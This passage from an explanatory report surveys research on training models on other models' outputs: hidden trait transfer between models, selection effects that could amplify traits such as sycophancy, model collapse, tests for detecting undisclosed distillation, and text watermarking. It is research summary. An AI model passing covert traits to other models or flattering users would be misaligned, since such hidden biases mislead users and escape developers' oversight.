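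A decoy direction, built from two sets of prompts about dolphins, also gave positive scores, so a positive score doesn't prove that the students still preferred owls. Vo and colleagues therefore took the difference between each generation-ten student and the original model, and used it as a steering vector in the original model. At the strongest setting they report in full, the original model mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers with the system prompt and 18.9% without it. Differences from the two control lineages produced no mentions of owls.

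So the change inside the students was enough to produce the preference in another model. But Vo and colleagues measured that change with the system prompt in place, so the experiment doesn't show how close the students were to naming owls without it. They also didn't test whether a model that no longer showed the preference at all could still pass it on.

### Visible traits over repeated rounds

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied traits that were visible in the training text. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and an ecstatic, mystical tone they call "bliss". In each round, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on the previous model's answers, and another model scored the trait's strength out of 100.

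The traits mostly held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed at about the same level, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 rounds. A visible trait may persist better than the owl preference because every answer gives the student a direct example of it. However, one study scored a trait's intensity, while the other counted mentions.

When models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, a trait's score rose by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 trials. This growth depended on small details. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that started from 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth round in a run that started from 26. Roe and colleagues repeated one of the successful runs ten times from the same first model with new random seeds, and the growth never recurred. These runs used only 30 or 40 answers per round, so a few unusual answers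 could probably strengthen or weaken the trait in the next model.

Models in which a trait grew stronger also tended to become incoherent. One reached nearly the maximum score for superstitious optimism, but its answers were mostly repeated lucky emojis. A developer would notice this failure long before using the model to train another.

### How selection can strengthen a trait

Developers often use graders or customer feedback to choose which answers to train on. If these choices favour a trait even slightly, they can outweigh the losses from copying.

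Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers shows some trait. A grader looks at random pairs of answers and keeps one from each. When only one of the two shows the trait, the grader keeps that one with probability $w$. The next model copies the selected answers but loses 10% of the trait, about the rate in the owl lineages. Its share is then

$$p'=0.9\,\big[p+p(1-p)(2w-1)\big]$$

Starting from 20%, the results are:

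| Grader keeps the answer with the trait | Share after ten generations | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 7% | 0% |
| 60% of the time | 29% | 44% |
| 70% of the time | 61% | 72% |

A rare trait grows whenever $0.9\times 2w$ is greater than 1, which happens when the grader favours it more than about 56% of the time. A grader who dislikes the trait makes it disappear faster. The calculation applies only to traits that affect the grader's choice, and a grader comparing lists of numbers would have no obvious reason to favour those from an owl-loving model.

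*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analysed a similar loop with two selectors. A company chooses which outputs to train on, and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share and keep online. If the two agree about which outputs are best, the share of all other outputs shrinks exponentially. If they partly agree, only the outputs that both rate highest survive. In an experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, both selectors preferred four-word answers, and the average length reached four words within ten rounds.

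The mathematics assumes that each model copies its training data perfectly, that preferences never change and that selected outputs eventually far outweigh the human data. Real lineages would probably change more slowly. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), a theoretical study of selectors with plural preferences, also disputes that selection must end in uniformity.

Roe and colleagues produced this kind of growth experimentally with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning. In each round, they treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's answers as rejected, and continued training the latest model instead of starting from a fresh copy. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew over successive rounds and became extreme in some runs. The answers often remained fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

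When Roe and colleagues restarted from the initial model in each round, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one configuration where it didn't, it stopped after the second round. Selection therefore had the strongest effect when its results also accumulated in the weights. The experiment relied on the strong assumption that users always prefer the newest model, but users may well reward particular traits. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a natural candidate because people may consistently prefer answers that agree with them.

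### Model collapse

Repeated training on model outputs can also reduce variety. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Early on, models lose information about rare cases. Later, their outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

A bell curve illustrates the process. Draw 100 samples from the original curve, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 samples from the new curve, and repeat. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the fitted curve tends to be too narrow. With the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance is

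$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{t+1}^2\mid\sigma_t^2\big]=\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)\sigma_t^2$$

After 100 generations, the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original. The median run keeps only about 13%. The average is higher because a few runs keep much more of their variance.

Statisticians can correct the fit by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance. This keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. After 100 generations of the corrected process, the median run has about 36% of its original variance, while a few runs with very high variance keep the average from falling. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run matters more than the average, because developers can't afford to train many lineages and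 average them.

The centre of the curve also moves. With the maximum-likelihood fit, after 100 generations it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started. So a lineage of models could both lose variety and acquire a bias that its first teacher did not have.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how long collapse takes. For data that follow a bell curve, the number of generations before collapse is roughly proportional to the number of samples in each generation, so a model trained on billions of examples would collapse very slowly from sampling error alone. Rare items disappear sooner. Under the paper's formula for word frequencies, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, while a word that occurs ten times has an 82% chance.

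Language models also develop errors that don't occur with a simple curve. In each generation, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on text that the previous generation had produced to replace a set of Wikipedia articles. Later generations produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would almost never have produced. When each round's training data included 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

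Selecting training data may make the loss uneven. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on accumulated synthetic data could strengthen skills the model already had while weakening others. An average test score could hide this change.

Researchers disagree about the danger partly because they use "model collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from the loss of rare data to error that grows without limit. They argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers delete all earlier data after each generation, which developers don't do in practice. They still regard the loss of rare data as a serious risk.

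### Why keeping the original data helps

If half of every training set consists of the same original samples, the variance can't fall below about half the variance of those samples, whatever the other half contains. Each model learns partly from the same original data, so errors don't simply add up from one generation to the next.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that the original data can help even when their share keeps shrinking. They analysed a series of linear models, each trained partly or wholly on its predecessors' outputs. Let $C$ be the first model's expected error. If each new dataset replaces the last, the error after $n$ generations is $Cn$. If the developer keeps everything, it is

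$$C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\leq\;C\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64\,C$$

Generation $i$ supplies a fraction $1/i$ of the accumulated data when it arrives, so its noise has $1/i^2$ of the effect on squared error. These terms shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. A third approach discards the earlier data but generates a larger synthetic dataset each time. The terms are then $1/i$, and their sum grows without limit.

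| Generations | Replace the data | Larger synthetic set each time | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 C | 1.0 C | 1.0 C |
| 10 | 10 C | 2.9 C | 1.5 C |
| 100 | 100 C | 5.2 C | 1.6 C |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. Error on unseen text rose when they replaced the original data with model output, and stayed level or fell when they kept the original data. That data consisted of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Keeping the original data therefore preserves whatever it contained, including its biases, and keeps human writing in the training set only if people wrote that data.

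Later work supports the remedy but adds limits. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* confirmed it for bell curves, the fine-tuning of language models and another statistical method. Kazdan et al., in *Collapse or Thrive*, considered developers who keep all the data but can train on only a fixed amount in each generation, and found that performance declined slowly. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. That result concerns the benefit of additional data, so it doesn't rule out error staying bounded from one generation to the next.

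None of these studies measured whether original data remove a particular trait, so a developer could prevent model collapse and still pass on a bias. Human text might dilute an inherited preference, but Vo and colleagues trained each student only on numbers its predecessor generated and left open the effect of mixing sources.

### Whether restricted web access weakens the remedy

Developers can still limit drift in new models by training them on the copies of restricted pages that they already have. Even the Apertus team, which removed text from old crawls when sites had since opted out, lost only a small part of its text.

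New human text is harder to replace. The mathematical results assume that the original data remain a correct description of the world, but news, scientific findings and language change. If reliable sites block crawlers while machine-written pages remain open, a larger share of what a crawler collects about recent events will come from models. Older human text won't contain the information needed to correct a model's mistakes about those events, such as the result of an election held last month.

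*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the remedies it reviews require control over the training loop, knowledge of which model wrote the data, or reliable labels. A developer collecting anonymous web pages may have none of these.

Small language communities are most at risk because they start with little text and some of their words and expressions are already rare. *Position* (2026), a paper on the threat to such communities, adds that filters for machine-written text may remove authentic but unusual writing. If a language has few websites, new restrictions on a handful of them could therefore remove much of the new human-written text that would keep rare usage in the training data.

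## Testing whether a finished model was trained on another's outputs

Outsiders who suspect undisclosed distillation usually have to look for evidence in the finished model. Several tests work without the developer's help or a watermark planted in the teacher's text. The best reliably identify a single teacher from a list that includes it, but determining whether distillation took place at all is much harder.

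### Why similar outputs are weak evidence

An obvious test is to find the possible teacher whose answers most resemble the suspect model's, but this can be unreliable. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried it on GPT-2 students they had fine-tuned on the outputs of five open-weight teachers, for tasks such as summarising news articles. Neither shared vocabulary nor similarity of meaning reliably identified the right teacher, and a classifier that used only similarity scores did barely better than chance. Different teachers can give similar answers because models from different companies train on many of the same web pages, and any two good summaries of one article will have a lot in common.

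Another test measures how well the suspect model predicts each candidate teacher's text, since a model usually predicts text better after training on it. But some text is easy for every model to predict, such as a short solution in standard wording. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this method identified the teacher for two of seven students of Llama 3.3 70B and for none of the twelve students of two other teachers.

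Sentence structure is more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and trained a classifier on the most common four-word patterns, such as article, adjective, noun, verb. The classifier identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that students inherit sentence patterns, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a company of training on another model's outputs.

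### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues deal with easily predicted text by measuring how much the suspect has changed. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose prompts from a public dataset. They don't have to be the prompts that the developer used.
2. Have every candidate teacher answer them.
3. Measure how well the suspect predicts each answer, and how well a reference model predicts it. The reference model is an earlier version of the suspect, ideally from just before the suspected distillation.
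4. Score each candidate by the improvement from the reference model to the suspect.

If $y_i^{(k)}$ is candidate $k$'s answer to prompt $x_i$, the score is

$$f_k(x_i)=\ell_R\big(x_i,y_i^{(k)}\big)-\ell_S\big(x_i,y_i^{(k)}\big)$$

where $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses per token of the reference model and the suspect. The candidate with the highest average score, $\bar s_k$, is the most likely teacher. Here is an example with invented losses:

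| Candidate | Reference model's loss | Suspect's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

B is the more likely teacher, because the suspect improves on the reference model much more for B's answers than for A's. On B's answers, it gives each token an average of about 1.5 times the probability that the reference model does (geometric mean). A test based on the suspect's losses alone would pick A, because the suspect predicts A's answers better than B's, but the reference model also predicts A's answers well.

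One candidate always comes out on top, even if none of them is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin between the two highest average scores:

$$\delta=\bar s_1-\bar s_2$$

In the example, the margin is 0.30. They conclude that distillation took place only if the margin is significantly above a threshold $\tau$ on two separate sets of prompts and the same candidate wins on both. The significance test corrects for having picked the best of several candidates.

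### How well it identifies a known teacher

To test the method, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on the answers of three teachers: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each run used about 1,000 questions, mostly mathematics, from one of two sets, and they kept the 19 resulting "student" models that had improved. Using questions from the other set, they identified the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Programming prompts also worked. In another experiment with one small student model, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of the three teachers.

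They then tested seven public models whose developers had disclosed training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The method identified R1 all seven times from ten candidates, which included Claude and OpenAI's o1 and o3. It never identified R1 when they removed R1's reasoning traces and scored only its final answers. This is a serious limitation because some closed models return only an answer or a summary of their reasoning.

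However, these seven students were trained on full traces. Results from the controlled students of Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate trace, suggest that a student trained only on answers can still be matched to its teacher, though by a smaller margin.

Unusual instructions to the teacher can also make it harder to identify. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama write its training answers in a special format, they identified it as the teacher for only two of four students. Showing each candidate teacher a few of the student's own answers to imitate raised this to three. The result also depends on the reference model. For Llama students trained on GPT-OSS's answers, the test worked every time with reference models that were already assistants, but never with base models that lacked that fine-tuning.

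### From a best match to a verdict

To find a threshold for the margin, Rawat and colleagues tested every student twice with each set of prompts, once with its real teacher among the candidates and once without. This gave 76 cases for the controlled students and 28 for the public ones.

| Models used to set the threshold | Models tested | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All controlled students | The same students | 85.5% |
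| All controlled students | Public students of R1 | 53.6% |
| Controlled students, leaving out one base model | Students built on that base model | 82.9% |
| Six public students of R1 | The seventh | 92.9% |
| Controlled students, leaving out one teacher | Students of that teacher | 60.5% |

The teacher was present in half of the cases, so always answering that a model was distilled would have been right 50% of the time. On public models, the threshold from the controlled students did hardly better than that. Refitting the threshold solved the problem for new students of a familiar teacher, but not for students of a new teacher.

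Rawat and colleagues suggest that this is because the size of the margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student. Teachers that write reasoning traces leave a strong signal, and under the full rule the test detected all 12 of their students but only one of Llama's seven. When the threshold came from other teachers and the real teacher was missing from the list, the test wrongly named a substitute for five of the 19 students. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only three teachers, but an accusation could easily be wrong if nobody has measured the teacher's usual signal.

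### Unusual characters from o1 and o3

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 often use characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Rawat and colleagues found that students pick up this habit. They scored each o1 answer twice, once as written and once with every such character replaced by a code, so that a bullet point became "\u2022". The difference is

$$\Delta=(\ell_S-\ell_R)_{\text{codes}}-(\ell_S-\ell_R)_{\text{characters}}$$

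A student of o1 should have improved more on the original characters than on the codes, so its $\Delta$ should be positive. $\Delta$ ranged from 0.057 to 0.073 for four students that Rawat and colleagues had trained on o1's outputs, and from −0.073 to 0.037 for nine models that they did not expect to have learned from o1 or o3. Three of those nine had a $\Delta$ significantly above zero, so the size of $\Delta$ matters more than its statistical significance. The researchers used only 100 questions from one dataset and call the result "a cue rather than standalone evidence".

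### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied both tests to well-known models whose training data are undisclosed. The clearest result was for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. They used its November 2024 preview as the reference model, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, ranked first by a wide margin on both sets of prompts. Alibaba may therefore have trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs between the two releases.

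For DeepSeek-R1, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top, and the character gap was 0.94. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, and the character gap was 0.32 or 0.83, depending on the reference model. These gaps are several times as large as those for the students deliberately trained on o1. R1 and GPT-OSS may have learned from far more o1 text than the 1,000 examples each student received. But the reference models were also a poor match. R1 was compared with the much smaller DeepSeek-MoE-16B, and the ranking and larger gap for GPT-OSS came from a comparison with GPT-2 XL, which is several generations older. A newer model might predict unusual characters much better than these reference models without having learned from o1.

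The rankings are also hard to interpret because the candidates may have learned from one another. If R1 and QwQ both learned from o1, GPT-OSS could resemble them because OpenAI had used o1 to train it too. OpenAI hides o1's original reasoning, which lowers o1's score. Rawat and colleagues describe these results as a "preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions". One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. However, the study also raises questions about OpenAI's own model.

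### Testing without an earlier version

A suitable reference model may not exist, or it may already have learned from the teacher. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, examined twelve public models that various groups had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. On mathematics prompts, the method of Rawat and colleagues identified R1 as the teacher for all twelve when the original base models were the references, but for only three when the R1 students were, because the comparison then measured mainly what had changed after the distillation. Even with the base models as references, the method identified R1 for none of the twelve on one set of conversational prompts and for four on another.

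Jang and colleagues propose a method that needs only text. Like Wadhwa and colleagues, they use part-of-speech patterns, here three to five words long. They build a profile of each candidate and discard the patterns that all the candidates use at similar rates. Then they calculate

$$Z(S,T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)}{\sigma(T)}$$

where $\delta_i(S,T)$ is the distance between the suspect's answer to prompt $i$ and candidate $T$'s profile, $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance for the other candidates' answers, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances. The lowest $Z$ marks the most likely teacher. Suppose the suspect is 0.28 from candidate A and 0.30 from B, while the other candidates average 0.29 from A and 0.40 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases. $Z$ is −0.2 for A and −2 for B. Most models are close to A, so only the closeness to B is remarkable.

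This method identified R1 for all twelve models on all four sets of prompts, and correctly did not identify it for the two original base models. In controlled tests with three teachers, it detected 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversations. When the real teacher was missing, it did not name another model instead.

But accuracy dropped sharply when the candidates included close relatives of the teacher, and in some experiments further fine-tuning made an earlier teacher impossible to identify. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a developer never used a teacher's outputs.

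In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a method for identifying which family of models, such as GPT or Claude, wrote a given text. For each of five families, they train a small add-on that helps a language model predict that family's text, then attribute an unknown text to the family whose add-on predicts it best. They also applied the method to publicly available models trained on a known teacher's outputs. It identified every teacher, even when students of the same teacher had different base models. For individual texts, accuracy fell from 99.7% on familiar subjects and model versions to 74.3% on new ones, so anyone using the method to trace distillation would probably have to retrain it as new teachers appear.

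### Shadow models and a p-value

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, estimate how often a test would wrongly implicate a developer, which a ranking of candidates doesn't show. They trained shadow models to show how a distilled model and an independent one would behave. They fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama 3.2 3B on reasoning traces from Qwen2.5 7B and another 50 on plain reference answers to the same kinds of questions.

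They then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. For each question, they fitted one bell curve to the results of the distilled models and another to those of the independent models. If $g_i$ is the suspect's result on question $i$, the total evidence is

$$\Lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{500}\log\frac{p(g_i\mid\text{distilled})}{p(g_i\mid\text{independent})}$$

The p-value depends on how many of the $M$ independent shadow models score at least as high as the suspect:

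$$p=\frac{1+\#\{m:\Lambda_m\geq\Lambda_{\text{suspect}}\}}{M+1}$$

If one of the 50 independent models scores as high as the suspect, $p$ is 2/51, or about 0.039. If none does, $p$ is 1/51, or about 0.020, the lowest value this test can give. A p-value of 0.001 would require 999 independent shadow models.

A single question hardly separated the distilled models from the independent ones, but all 500 together separated them completely. The test flagged every distilled model and no independent one. It also flagged models trained on paraphrased reasoning, although their scores were closer to those of the independent models.

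These results come from favourable conditions. The questions came from the suspect's own training data, which in practice a provider could know only from its account logs. The shadow models shared the suspect's base model and training method. The independent models had trained on answers without reasoning traces, and a student of some other reasoning model might resemble the distilled group more than these models did, so a low p-value doesn't clearly rule out a different teacher.

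### Finding the questions used for distillation

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, try to determine which questions a developer used, whoever the teacher was. This can reveal that a student practised on the questions of a public exam used to rank models. The tester usually has the question but not the teacher's answer, so the method relies on how confidently the student writes its own answer. The score is

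$$\text{TPD}(q)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\big(\max(0,\tau-p_i)\big)^{0.6}$$

TPD stands for token probability deviation. Here $p_i$ is the probability the student gave the $i$-th token it wrote, $\tau$ is a reference probability that the researchers set to 1, and $E$ is the number of tokens with a probability below $\tau$. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 would score about 0.14, and one with probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 would score about 0.47. The lower score suggests that the student has seen the question before.

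For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the S1 dataset, a question from the training data scored lower than an unseen one 91.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, this fell to 72.8% and 64.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even in the best case, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen questions caught only 47% of the questions used in training. The method is therefore better for estimating whether a student model has seen a large part of a test than for proving that it saw a particular question.

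### Family trees and shared weights

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, apply methods from population genetics to 111 open and 45 closed models. They treat a model as a population, the opening of a text as a gene, and the possible continuations as variants of that gene. The similarity of two models is

$$S(P_1,P_2)=\frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{t}P_1(t\mid c)\,P_2(t\mid c)}{\sqrt{\sum_{c}\sum_{t}P_1(t\mid c)^2\;\sum_{c}\sum_{t}P_2(t\mid c)^2}}$$

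where $P(t\mid c)$ is how often a model continues opening $c$ with $t$, and the distance between the models is $-\log S$. Suppose there is one opening, which one model continues with "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20% of the time, while another does so 60% and 40% of the time. Their similarity is 0.94 and their distance 0.06. Yax and colleagues recommend 128 openings with 32 continuations each, or 4,096 short queries per model, and compare only the first four characters so that different tokenizers don't affect the result.

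The resulting trees grouped most models into their known families, and for five models descended from Mistral 7B the tree matched the documented history. But in the large tree, OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model were close together even though they came from three different organisations, probably because they had all trained on versions of Common Crawl. A short distance between two models therefore suggests a connection but doesn't show whether it came from shared weights, shared web pages or distillation. The method also places every model at the tip of a branch, even if it is the ancestor of others in the tree, and can put the root in the wrong place.

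Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test specifically for shared weights, which result when a developer makes the suspect model by modifying another, its parent. They give the suspect and the possible parent random prompts and count how often the first tokens of their answers match. They then check whether the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches each of a set of control models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships.

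Using more prompts revealed more relationships but also caused more false alarms, because the test began to pick up weak similarities between unrelated models. Good control models were essential to the test. With only four, chosen at random, fewer than 10% of the parents it named in the more varied collection were correct. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes returning a set of models that includes all the true relatives with a chosen probability.

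Hidden traits pass mainly between models with the same starting weights, so testing for a shared base model can help show whether a suspected teacher could have passed on such a trait. A shared base model doesn't show that one model trained on the other's outputs.

### What access each test needs

| Test | What it looks for | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | The most likely teacher | Probabilities from the suspect and an earlier version, and the candidates' text, preferably with reasoning |
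| Jang and colleagues | The most likely teacher | Text from the suspect and the candidates |
| Ko and colleagues | The most similar model family | Text from the suspect and a large collection from each family |
| Chen and Du | Distillation from one named teacher | Questions from the suspect's training data, the teacher's reasoning, the suspect's base model, and dozens of shadow models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions used in distillation | Probabilities of the tokens the suspect writes |
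| Yax and colleagues | General similarity | Thousands of short continuations from each model |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Shared weights | First tokens from the suspect, the candidates and the controls |

Tests that need the suspect model's probabilities work best on open-weight models, since closed models often don't provide them. Text-only tests can also be harder to apply to closed models. Yax and colleagues had to analyse most closed models separately because chat interfaces add hidden text to each prompt, which changes the text the model is continuing.

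### Several teachers and teachers of teachers

Most of the evidence for these tests comes from students with one teacher, but commercial models often have several, as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra does. If two teachers leave equally strong signals, the margin between the top candidates shrinks, and the rule of Rawat and colleagues could fail to identify either. Jang and colleagues found traces of two teachers in Dream-7B, which had trained on answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they knew which two to look for, and their usual test identifies only one teacher.

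Developers also have one model rewrite another's text. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their test would then identify the original author, the rewriter, a mixture of the two or neither.

A teacher's own teacher causes a similar problem. If R1 learned from o1 and another model learned from R1, that model may resemble both. Reassuringly, when Rawat and colleagues removed R1 from the candidates for its seven public students, no other model passed the test, even though o1 and the QwQ preview were still candidates. But the wrong verdicts for controlled students show that the same result can't be relied on with other teachers.

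Even a correct match doesn't show how the text reached the student. It may have come from crawled web pages, which is how DeepSeek says OpenAI's answers got into V3's training data.

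## Watermarks, account logs and disclosure records

Tests that need no preparation have to infer which model was the teacher from its resemblance to the student. Companies can create stronger evidence in advance. The teacher's provider can watermark the model's text and log who requested it, and the student's developer can publish a record of the student's training data.

### Marking text with a secret pattern

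The simplest watermark favours a secret set of tokens. Before the model writes each token, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the raw score of every green token, which multiplies its odds relative to any red token by $e^{\delta}$.

Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "grey", which is on the green list, or "overcast", which is on the red list. With $\delta=2$, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. If the model gives "4" a probability of 99.9% after "2 + 2 =", it still writes "4" more than 99% of the time when "4" is on the red list. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so readers don't see any one word become unusually common.

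Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If green tokens make up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary and a text has $T$ tokens, $g$ of them green, the score is

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, a 200-token text with 120 green tokens has a $z$ of 20/7.07, or 2.8. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 430 passages. A 400-token text with the same proportion of green tokens has a $z$ of 4, which unmarked text would reach about once in 30,000 passages.

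Favouring green tokens changes how the model writes, but other watermarks change only the source of the randomness used to choose among tokens. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds on one of these, called Gumbel-max. For each candidate token $v$, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to calculate a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the model's probability for $v$.

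Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.7 and an $R$ of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.3 and an $R$ of 0.9. The values are 0.37 for "overcast" and 0.70 for "grey", so the model writes "grey". Averaged over all possible keys, it would still write "overcast" 70% of the time. But the chosen tokens tend to have a high $R$, which a key holder can check.

These watermarks are entering general use because the EU has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU from that date have marked their output since launch. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the company uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which also changes only the source of randomness, and applies it worldwide. The pattern is sparser in factual passages and code, where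 the model has fewer equally good choices. This makes it less useful against distillation, since the campaigns Anthropic alleged mostly collected programming and tool-use outputs.

### How the pattern survives in a student

If watermarked text has "grey" after "cold and" more often than the teacher would normally write it, a student trained on that text learns to write "grey" there more often too. Over many such contexts, the student's word choices match the green lists slightly more often than chance, even though the student never had the key. Researchers call this effect radioactivity.

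Sander and colleagues demonstrated the effect in language models in 2024. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that their test detected it with a p-value of 10⁻⁵ when no more than 5% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes the most sensitive version of the test, called reading mode. The tester feeds known marked text into the suspect model, records the token it considers most likely at each position, and counts how many are green. The tester needs both the marked text and access to the model's predictions. A provider that can only read a closed model's answers has to look for a much weaker signal.

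Sander and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 solve mathematics problems under three watermarks, including SynthID. They kept about 2,000 to 2,400 correct solutions per watermark and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5 3B. Reading mode detected all three watermarks in the students, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal. This shows that a mark can survive in mathematical reasoning, but the conditions were ideal for detection because every training example carried the mark and the researchers tested the students on those same examples.

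### How much marked text a test needs

In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) had a model write watermarked paraphrases of 1,500 documents about fictional events. They mixed varying amounts of these paraphrases into ordinary training text and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on the result.

| Training | Tokens marked with the key | Share of training | Result |
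|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 131 million tokens | 71,000 | 0.05% | Little better than chance |
| Fine-tuning on 131 million tokens | 8.3 million | 6.3% | Marked and unmarked models fully separated |
| Pretraining on 10.5 billion tokens | 0.5 million | 0.005% | No clear difference |
| Pretraining on 10.5 billion tokens | 8 million | 0.077% | Clear difference only in models trained from scratch |

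Repetition made marked cases easier to detect. When the models saw the 71,000 tokens 16 times, which made them roughly 1% of the fine-tuning data, the test separated 96 marked cases from 96 unmarked ones. The pretraining results are less certain because each setting had only two marked models.

A developer who fine-tunes mainly on one watermarked teacher's answers should therefore be fairly easy to detect for anyone with access to the student's predictions, but a few watermarked pages in a web crawl would probably go unnoticed. In the same experiments, detection methods that needed no watermark worked almost perfectly, but they required access to the model's losses and often a set of reference models.

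Dataset publishers can use a watermark that is detectable in a suspected model's ordinary output, without relying on the model's predictions. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) made small edits to text so that randomly chosen pairs of words appeared together more often. They detected the pattern in fine-tuned models with p-values below 0.01, even when marked data made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens.

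Later training can weaken such marks, although *Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports that one was still easy to detect after further training on a large unmarked dataset.

### How often the tests accuse an innocent model

The calculated error rates for watermarked text seem dependable. Sander and colleagues ran their detectors on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded the limit they had set.

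Testing a model is harder. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that one of their keys gave high scores even to models that had never trained on marked text, probably because its green lists happened to match words the original model already preferred. To account for such coincidences, they score the suspect with the real key and many random ones. If the real key ranks $r$-th among $M$ keys, the p-value is

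$$p=\frac{r}{M}$$

The test used a million keys, so a real key ranked 50th would have a p-value of 0.00005. The method is valid on average over randomly chosen keys, but an unlucky key can produce false alarms with a particular model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that data owners first test their keys on unmarked models and discard any keys that score high.

### Marks that pass through grades

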